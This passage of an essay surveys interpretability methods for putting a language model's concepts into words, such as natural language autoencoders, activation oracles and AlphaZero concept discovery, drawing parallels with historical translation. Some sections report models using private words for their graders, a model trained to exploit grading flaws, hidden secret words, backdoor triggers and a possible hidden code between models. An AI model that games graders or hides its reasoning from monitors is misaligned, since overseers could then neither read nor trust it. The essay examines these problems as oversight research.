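The synonyms may also describe the starting word instead of the concept. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", none of which closed more than 2 per cent of the gap. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports the same fault in models that handle images and text. When its researchers simply asked such a model to describe a token they had trained, it usually described the token they had started from. This doesn't always happen.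 Park and colleagues started from "general", and their model's synonyms for "~kidmode" included "childlike" and "simple". The model also produced two words that don't exist in English, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", perhaps in a failed attempt to write "~kidmode".

A long description can pass a plug-in evaluation for the wrong reason, because the evaluation shows only that two phrases have similar effects on one measure, and they may still differ in meaning. The training data for wrong answers consisted of factually wrong or otherwise flawed responses. The description that closed 127 per cent of the gap described answers that were confused or unhelpfully brief, often a random word or string of characters. Such answers score well because they are wrong, but an overseer who read the description would watch for gibberish and could miss a fluent answer containing a false date.

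*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can put a learned embedding into words. The researchers told a Qwen model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only the numbers. They then trained 128 embeddings to make an unmodified copy of the model produce similar numbers, and asked the copy to write them out as ordinary text. Because the copy sometimes wrote a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant instead, they generated many candidate sentences and kept those that best predicted the numbers.

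In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting text named the right animal. Seven methods that searched for a suitable text without asking the model to describe the embeddings never did. Hu and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could check the description itself as well as its effects. But the answer was always something like "you love cats", which English expresses easily. The experiment doesn't show what a model would write about a concept that English lacks. (Other researchers train a separate model to describe activations.)

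### Whether people understand the word

These experiments test new words on models. None of them tests whether a person who learns "likely" or "good$_M$" can use the word correctly or predict what the model will classify as an instance of it.

In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Rudinger, Ki and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with human slang. They taught eight recent English coinages, such as "delulu" and "brain rot", to 234 people whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese. Each learner saw a word in a social media post, usually with some help, then wrote a message using it. Native speakers rated the messages. An AI explanation of about 95 words, with usage examples, improved the ratings most compared with the post alone. But no form of help made a clear difference when learners judged whether other people's messages used a word appropriately. Learners also tended to rate their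 own messages more highly than native speakers did.

An overseer who feels she understands a model's word could easily make the same mistake, so researchers would have to compare her use of the word with the model's activations or behaviour.

### What coined words did in China and Japan

The Buddhist translator Xuanzang, who worked in seventh-century China, wrote out the sound of some Sanskrit terms in Chinese characters instead of translating them. Saitō (2017), in *Buddhist Translations Past, Present, and Future*, translates a passage that lists his reasons.

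| Reason to keep the sound | Example |
|---|---|
| The term is secret | *dhāraṇī*, a kind of incantation |
| It has several meanings | *bhagavat*, a title of the Buddha with six meanings |
| The thing does not exist in China | The jambu tree |
| Earlier translators kept the sound | The term for supreme enlightenment |
| The foreign word inspires more respect | *prajñā*, "wisdom" |

The reasons about meaning also apply to model concepts. A translator who chose one Chinese word for *bhagavat* would have lost most of its six meanings. An existing word for a direction could likewise commit the reader to one part of what the direction represents, and a new word avoids this. The other reasons have little to do with a gap in the language. According to the passage, Chinese could express "supreme enlightenment", and the only problem with the ordinary Chinese word for wisdom was that it sounded casual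 and shallow. An overseer should be wary of a term kept obscure to sound impressive, because her job is to question the model.

Tibetan translators of the same scriptures instead translated most of these terms by meaning. They called the Buddha *sangs rgyas*, roughly "one who has awakened and opened up". Saitō thinks this was easier in Tibet because the Tibetans had no similar philosophical concepts to cause misunderstandings. Chinese translators did, and some had used the Daoist word for "nothingness" to translate the Buddhist idea of emptiness. The Tibetans also worked with Indian scholars and compiled glossaries to keep their terms consistent, one of which explained the translations of more than 400 terms. Like the Chinese translators, people who write about language models have many existing words they may be tempted to use, but they could still compile glossaries as the Tibetans did.

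A new word can also hide the fact that nobody understands it. In nineteenth-century Japan, translators combined Chinese characters to coin many words for Western ideas. Nishi Amane first translated "philosophy" as *kitetsugaku*, in which *ki*, "hope", stood for the "love" in "love of wisdom". Japanese speakers preferred words of two characters, so it became *tetsugaku* and lost that part of the meaning. Yanabu (2009), in *Translation in Japan*, says that young readers who meet such a word assume it must have some deep meaning, even though they cannot say what it is. He calls this the cassette effect, after an old word for a jewel box, because people who can't see inside the box suppose that it holds something splendid.

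Yanabu finds the same effect in Japanese temples, where worshippers bow more deeply because they do not understand the scriptures, and in advertisements that emphasize 1,000 milligrams of taurine. He also sees a benefit in the effect, because it helps people accept something foreign before they understand it, which gives them a chance to learn. But they may give the word a new meaning of their own and believe they have understood the original.

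His evidence consists of examples, and nobody has tested the effect on overseers. If overseers are also affected, there is less reason to hope that a strange label will remind readers of what they don't know. A report that "sentiment$_M$ rose by a third" sounds precise even to someone who has no idea what sentiment$_M$ covers. A coined word is safer if readers can look up its definition, some examples and the cases that researchers have not yet checked.

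### False friends in written reasoning

A coined word at least looks unfamiliar, but overseers may not notice when a model uses an ordinary English word in a sense of its own. Such a word resembles a false friend, which looks the same in two languages but means something different in each, like the Japanese *feminist*. This is a particular problem for overseers who read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

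*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several cases. The researchers followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training that rewarded success at tasks, before any safety training. During this stage, the model used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more and more often, and increasingly used them to mean whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the task. A reader who saw "scoreboard" in the model's reasoning could reasonably have taken it for part of the task.

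The researchers had to review a lot of text by hand to notice these words. Stranger ones, such as "overshadows" and "illusions", are easier to spot because they make no sense where they appear. The same study discusses GPT-5's use of "Redwood". The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly guessed that it was being tested but named Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as the tester. The model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, so what looks like a factual error may not have been about that organisation at all.

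In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo suggests that such words are more like the shorthand people use in notes to themselves, though an overseer might suspect that a model uses them to hide its intentions. Their use grew even faster on ordinary tests of ability than on alignment tests, which fits his view. He also says that their meanings change with context and never become fixed. This makes it hard to convince a sceptic that a particular passage shows bad intentions rather than confusion.

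Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, suggest that private meanings arise when training rewards only the final answer, because nothing then keeps the model's reasoning in normal English. Training a model to imitate written examples prevents this drift, since the examples include the reasoning. They expected the language to drift most when a model has to discover a new way of solving a problem.

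To test this, they trained three small models on school mathematics problems, sometimes by reward and sometimes by imitation. They then showed other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. Reward training made the reasoning harder to follow than imitation did for the Llama and Gemma models, which could solve very few of the problems before training. There was almost no difference for the Qwen model, which could already solve about 61 per cent of them. The trained models are tiny by current standards, and the readers were models too, so the experiment is weak evidence of how hard a leading model's reasoning has become for people to follow.

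Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they conclude that legible reasoning may have to suffer as models improve. The proof depends on how they define drift:

$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities predict what people would write in response, including their final answers. People sometimes give wrong answers, so this measure of drift grows without limit as a model approaches perfect accuracy, even if the model explains itself in flawless English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model writes the reasoning people would use for a wrong answer and then gives the right one, the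 reasoning must have changed its meaning. But a model could also learn to write better reasoning in ordinary words, so the theorem does not show that overseers must give up legibility.

A glossary of false friends compiled for one model may be wrong for another, even if both started from the same model and trained on the same problems. Sullivan and Koller repeated each training run five times with different random choices. The Llama and Gemma models that learned by reward were worse at following each other's reasoning than those that learned by imitation, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction.

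## Describing the concept in existing words

A coined name for a concept still needs an explanation, usually in words the reader already knows. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have developed an especially strict way of writing such explanations. They argue that every language can express about 65 basic meanings, such as "someone", "want", "know", "say" and "because", and they define other words using only these. Wierzbicka defines lying as saying something to somebody, knowing that it is not true, because you want them to think it is true. She adds that people think it is bad to do this.

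A definition like this is easy to compare with a model's behaviour because each part is a separate claim. The hypothetical "deception" component described earlier fired on jokes and lines in plays as well as on lies, so only the first two parts of Wierzbicka's definition would fit it.

The main objection is that the basic meanings may not be universal. In Yankunytjatjara, an Australian language, the verb *kulini* covers both thinking and hearing. Defenders of the list reply that such a verb has two separate meanings, one of which is "think". But they could give a similar reply whenever a language seems to lack a word, which makes the claim of universality hard to refute.

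Readers can also misunderstand an accurate paraphrase by fitting it to what they expect. In 1982, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and two colleagues described this problem among psychiatric patients who had agreed to take part in research. Many believed that doctors would choose the treatment that suited them best, even in studies that assigned treatments at random. They made this mistake even though their language has the word "random". People running trials in a language with no word for "randomisation" or "placebo" have to rely on the description alone.

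### A round trip through English

Nobody knows the correct paraphrase of an activation, so researchers can't train a model on correct examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by training two models together. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information that distinguishes this activation from others. Anthropic has used this method to audit new Claude models.

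The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and replace one token's embedding in that prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a fitted linear formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

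Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description of it written by the verbalizer $V$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. If $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $R(z)$ is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

This formula doesn't require readable English, so two powerful models could pass the information in a code of their own. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation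 at the same point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

After that, the summaries are no longer needed. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to reconstruct the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the closest reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable.

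### What the reconstruction score measures

To judge whether an error is large or small, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always guesses the average activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of $\mathcal{L}_0$ that the descriptions eliminate:

$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}$$

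Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The warm start brings the score to 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. For example, a rise from 0.35 to 0.7 cuts the error from 65 to 30 per cent of what guessing the average would give.

A score of 70 per cent does not mean that 70 per cent of the description is true, or that it covers 70 per cent of the model's concepts. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. "The woman in the red hat" may be enough to find someone at a party, but it does not explain why she came, and it would work even if the hat were orange. Later audits, including *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), have examined how little a good score guarantees.

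Descriptions can also become less useful as the reconstruction score rises. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained verbalizers for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them throughout training. During the first 100 rounds, the descriptions improved on every test. After that, they became less likely to reveal how the model was solving a maths problem or when a passage of prose was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such details may do little to help the reconstructor, so the verbalizer replaces them with more helpful ones.

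To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their points lowered the score only slightly, and this drop did not grow over training. Since few codes based on particular English words would survive translation, the reconstructor was probably relying on the meaning. Shortening a description to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but this also removes information. The writing got steadily worse during training, which makes the descriptions harder for an overseer to read.

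### Tracing a fault to its cause

The clearest case of a description helping an overseer involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. When one user mentioned vodka in an English message, Claude replied in Russian. The descriptions had started mentioning Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still replied in Russian.

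They then studied five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions referred to the new language well before Claude switched to it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. Claude seemed to have fixated on the idea that the user was really a speaker of that language.

This suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind. The descriptions helped the researchers decide where to look but did not prove the explanation, which the data confirmed independently.

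The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what Claude does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse and cheese, had the reconstructor produce activations from both versions, and added the difference between the two to Claude's activation. When they scaled up the difference enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

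In a harder test, an AI auditor had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors that could read descriptions of the model's activations found this motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. Descriptions from a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them, so descriptions, like feature labels, can't show that a concept is absent.

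### Which statements to believe

The descriptions contain many confabulations, or fluent but false claims. One described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle, but the text never mentioned it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from the descriptions and judge each one against the original text. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to details that recur.

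Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show which individual claims were false. Longer training did not make false claims rarer. All these results concern claims about the text the model was reading. Overseers mostly want to know about the model's plans and beliefs, which can't be checked against a text. A theme that recurs in descriptions of a model's plans is a reasonable lead, but nobody has shown that repetition makes such a claim as reliable as one about the text.

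Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a short final stage of training, in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Even with the short stage, the descriptions less often named concepts that the researchers had added to the model's activations.

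The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. It raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to save money by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made it easier to notice that a model was inventing data, because signs of the invention were present throughout the passage, but harder to recover secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of a response. An overseer who doesn't know what she is looking for can't tell in advance what the averaging will hide.

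### Asking questions about an activation

An overseer with a particular worry may prefer to ask about it directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer such questions. An activation oracle receives one or more activations and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and answers in English. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, in which it answers questions about a model's instructions, classifies a text, or predicts the words just before or after the activations.

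The oracles could then do tasks they had not been trained on. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The best oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Oracles also take much less computing time to train. One for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 processor-hours, whereas the reinforcement learning for the much smaller Gemma model took nearly 600.

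However, a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can make a plausible guess, while a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without being prompted. Unprompted descriptions can also reveal things that people wouldn't think to ask about, as probably happened in the language-switching case. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrongly without indicating any uncertainty.

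Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, detected some of these guesses simply by asking the oracle about the secret word ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Single replies were right 46.6 per cent of the time and accepted answers 94.3 per cent, but the oracle reached this agreement in only 19.4 per cent of cases. They also made oracles less vague by training them on questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, choosing questions for which the earlier text would not reveal the answer. The improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

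### Whose knowledge the description contains

A correct answer from an oracle or verbalizer may reveal nothing about the model under study. If the original text can be recovered from the activation, the verbalizer could answer using that text and its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as what currency a country uses.

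One study compared verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw the text but no activations. With a Llama model, the trained verbalizer and the copy both averaged 64 per cent on the test questions. With a Ministral model, the verbalizer scored 61 per cent and the copy 68. A good score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has found anything in the activations beyond what is in the input text.

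Li and colleagues then created questions that required knowledge only the target model had. They invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, and trained the target on their biographies. When the facts matched what one might guess from a person's name, the trained verbalizer got the country of origin right 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3 per cent. When they made up both the names and the facts outright, the verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned them. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the verbalizers were more likely to give the original, stereotyped answers than the ones that model had learned.

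Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own version of the shuffled facts and got somewhat better results. For the open models, training raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 accuracy reached 35 per cent. Their oracles had evidently recovered some knowledge that was not in the text. But the open models could answer more than 80 per cent of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles failed to recover most of the models' knowledge.

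The later autoencoders also convey more than a summary of the text would. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they were tested on models trained never to say a secret word, and they named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read a few descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

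This is good evidence that a model can represent something it fails to report. It does not show that an ordinary reader couldn't have found the information in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. An overseer should therefore first ask a strong model to read the transcript, then check what the descriptions add to its findings.

### When the concept needs more than one word

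Some methods rank existing expressions instead of describing the concept freely. A "lens" lists the tokens that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. It is fast, but it splits any name that takes several tokens, so "black hole" might appear only as "black".

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to whole phrases. The method uses the tokens from a lens as possible first words and has the model complete them into candidate phrases. It then puts each candidate into a fixed sentence, computes a direction for it from the model's activations, and ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the original activation. The ranking ignores how probable each phrase was, so it does not favor a phrase for being familiar.

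One test of this approach used 2,400 incomplete sentences that each relied on an unnamed concept. For example, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a model should first identify the object as a black hole and then identify the boundary as its event horizon. Across five models, the right concept appeared among the top ten results for 36.6 per cent of the sentences with one lens and 54.5 per cent with the other. A method that used a fixed list of 38,400 concepts reached 21.7 per cent. Replacing one concept's direction with another's often changed the model's answer to match the new concept.

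A phrase describing a model's concept can reveal something missing from the model's answer. A Llama model answered that Noor was the youngest in both of two puzzles, although one of them contradicted itself. The top-ranked concept was "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the other.

Most of the method's failures occurred because the right phrase was not among its candidates. When the researchers added that phrase themselves, it ranked in the top ten between 80 and 99 per cent of the time. This matters for lexical gaps because, if English has no phrase for a concept, no candidate can be right, but the method will still return the closest ones.

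### Unfamiliar concepts in familiar terms

A natural language autoencoder could make the same mistake, and it would be harder to notice, because the autoencoder learns to write from human-style summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these summaries from the text, without access to the activations, so the verbalizer at first learns Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary documents instead of conversations with an assistant, but did not study this carefully.

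The finished verbalizers keep at least the style of Claude's summaries, writing short paragraphs with topic headings. Reinforcement learning could in principle correct a misleading choice of concept, because a better description should lead to a better reconstruction. But it doesn't reward the correction if the familiar description already identifies the activation well enough, and the penalty for changing style discourages unusual wording.

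Other verbalizers provide more direct evidence of this distortion. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads a phrase that gives an object an unexpected colour, such as "a blue banana", and a second prompt asks what colour the activation represents. According to Gong and colleagues' summary, the test shows that familiar word associations can override what the activation contains. The verbalizers that gave stereotyped answers about invented people had the same fault.

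In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave autoencoders artificial activations made by adding and subtracting words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the expected result, which here would be "queen", and rarely the subtracted word. These descriptions may be accurate, but a verbalizer would also produce them if it tended to replace an unusual combination with the nearest ordinary concept.

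In safety tests, the descriptions often suggested that Claude believed it was being tested, even when Claude never wrote this. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, and such descriptions became less common or stayed at the same level. They also pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the descriptions changed as expected.

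Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but object that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that registered only the artificial style of a prompt, or the layout of a typical exam question, would respond in the same way. The two readings would lead an overseer to expect different behaviour from the model when a real user's request looks like an exam.

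The hidden words in these tests were ordinary ones, such as "moon" and "ship", so success in finding them is little evidence of how a verbalizer would handle concepts for which people have no word. Nor does any of this prove that autoencoders misdescribe such concepts. A better test would use a concept that has no English word but whose boundaries researchers know, like the "likely" answers that Hewitt and colleagues taught to Gemma.

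### What words may leave out

Some of what a model represents may be impossible to put into words. An autoencoder with a score of 0.7 fails to reconstruct 30 per cent of the variation in the activations. Some of that variation may be impossible to express in English, but some may be lost because the descriptions are short or the training was imperfect.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) offers some evidence that models can put only a small part of their processing into words. It identifies a set of activity patterns in Claude, each linked to a word. Claude can usually report these patterns when asked, but is less able to report others. Only a few dozen of the word-linked patterns are active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity.

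In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but continued the passage in Spanish when asked to do so. So it must have had some other representation of the language that it used for writing but not for answering questions.

Yet anybody can describe that other representation in English, as information that the passage is in Spanish. The experiment shows a limit on what a model can report about itself, not on what words can express. The size of the reportable part also depends on the method. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes, the lens finds only concepts that match single tokens, so it misses many that people could describe in a phrase.

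*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares two ways of using a Llama model to classify requests by the capabilities they call for. Probes on the model's activations got all three labels right 94 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers did so 68 per cent of the time. The labels were in plain English, so existing words could express what the model failed to state.

In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a chess engine's knowledge can't be faithfully translated into text. They base this on an experiment in which they connected a language model to the engine in two ways. One version received a written list of the engine's best moves, with probabilities and values. The other also received the engine's internal state, converted into 32 embeddings. The second version did better on tasks such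 as commenting on games and judging how interesting a puzzle was, and its advantage grew during training.

The experiment shows only that this particular text left out useful information. The list didn't cover how well the pieces worked together or how safe the king was, and chess players have words for both. A fairer test would compare the embeddings with the best description a trained verbalizer could write.

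Perhaps the most worrying possibility is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other techniques can detect it, and they don't know whether an autoencoder would do better. If the autoencoder failed, researchers who had found the trigger some other way could still show an overseer the inputs that activate the backdoor.

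## Teaching the concept through examples

Showing people inputs can explain many concepts besides backdoor triggers. An overseer who sees enough cases may learn to recognise a concept without having a word for it. Chess coaches teach this way when they set puzzles that share a theme, such as sacrificing a piece, and students pick up the idea by looking for the right moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used puzzles to teach four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, some concepts that AlphaZero seemed to have and people did not.

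### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's choices

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses it to explore many lines of play, each a sequence of moves and replies. The search ends with one preferred line and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if AlphaZero is planning around some concept, its activations should contain more of that concept along the preferred line than along a rejected one. They therefore looked for the simplest vector $v$ that fits this pattern:

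$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the rejected one, and $T$ is the length of the lines. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the search needs some minimum gap between the two scores.)

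Suppose activations had two entries. The preferred line produced (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the rejected line produced (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) is a candidate because it scores the preferred line higher after both moves, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails because it scores the preferred line lower after the second move, 2 against 3.

Many candidates fit a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down by adding rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs whose two lines the search had rated almost equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

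Schut and colleagues also looked where unfamiliar concepts seemed most likely. They used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move. They then ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions that each set occupied. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In another, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. They took their concepts from these two layers. The differences are only 5 and 3 per cent, and a direction is only a rough proxy for a concept, so the counts give a reason to look in these layers but little more.

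### Choosing concepts worth teaching

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes for each vector, meaning positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. They then tried to teach each vector's concept to another network.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, Schut and colleagues chose the latest version that picked the finished AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes, so that the student knew chess but not the concept. They trained it to match the finished AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They report that the 20 per cent rule led them to discard 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

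Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes could achieve what had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than those trained on random positions did, so the prototypes evidently taught some general chess skill as well as the concept.

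The last filter was a novelty score, which measures whether AlphaZero's games account for a vector better than human games do:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The vectors $u_i^{h}$ are $k$ basic directions that the network's activations occupy during grandmasters' games, and the vectors $u_i^{a}$ are the corresponding directions for AlphaZero's games. The weights $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are those that rebuild $v$ most closely. The score is the error in rebuilding $v$ from human games minus the error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried.

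This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. A positive score means that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. Some grandmasters may still know the idea but rarely get to use it.

### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test, and no two grandmasters had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to solve puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero preferred. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

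| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version of the study by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. Either way, that grandmaster solved only one more than before.

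The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than it looks. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5 per cent of the time.

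Even if the improvement is real, its cause is unclear, because there was no comparison group. Seeing any of AlphaZero's games might have prompted the grandmasters to look for slow, odd-looking moves, which were often the answer. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. They had controlled for the same problem in the student networks by training some of them on random positions. They could have run an equivalent check by showing a few grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games.

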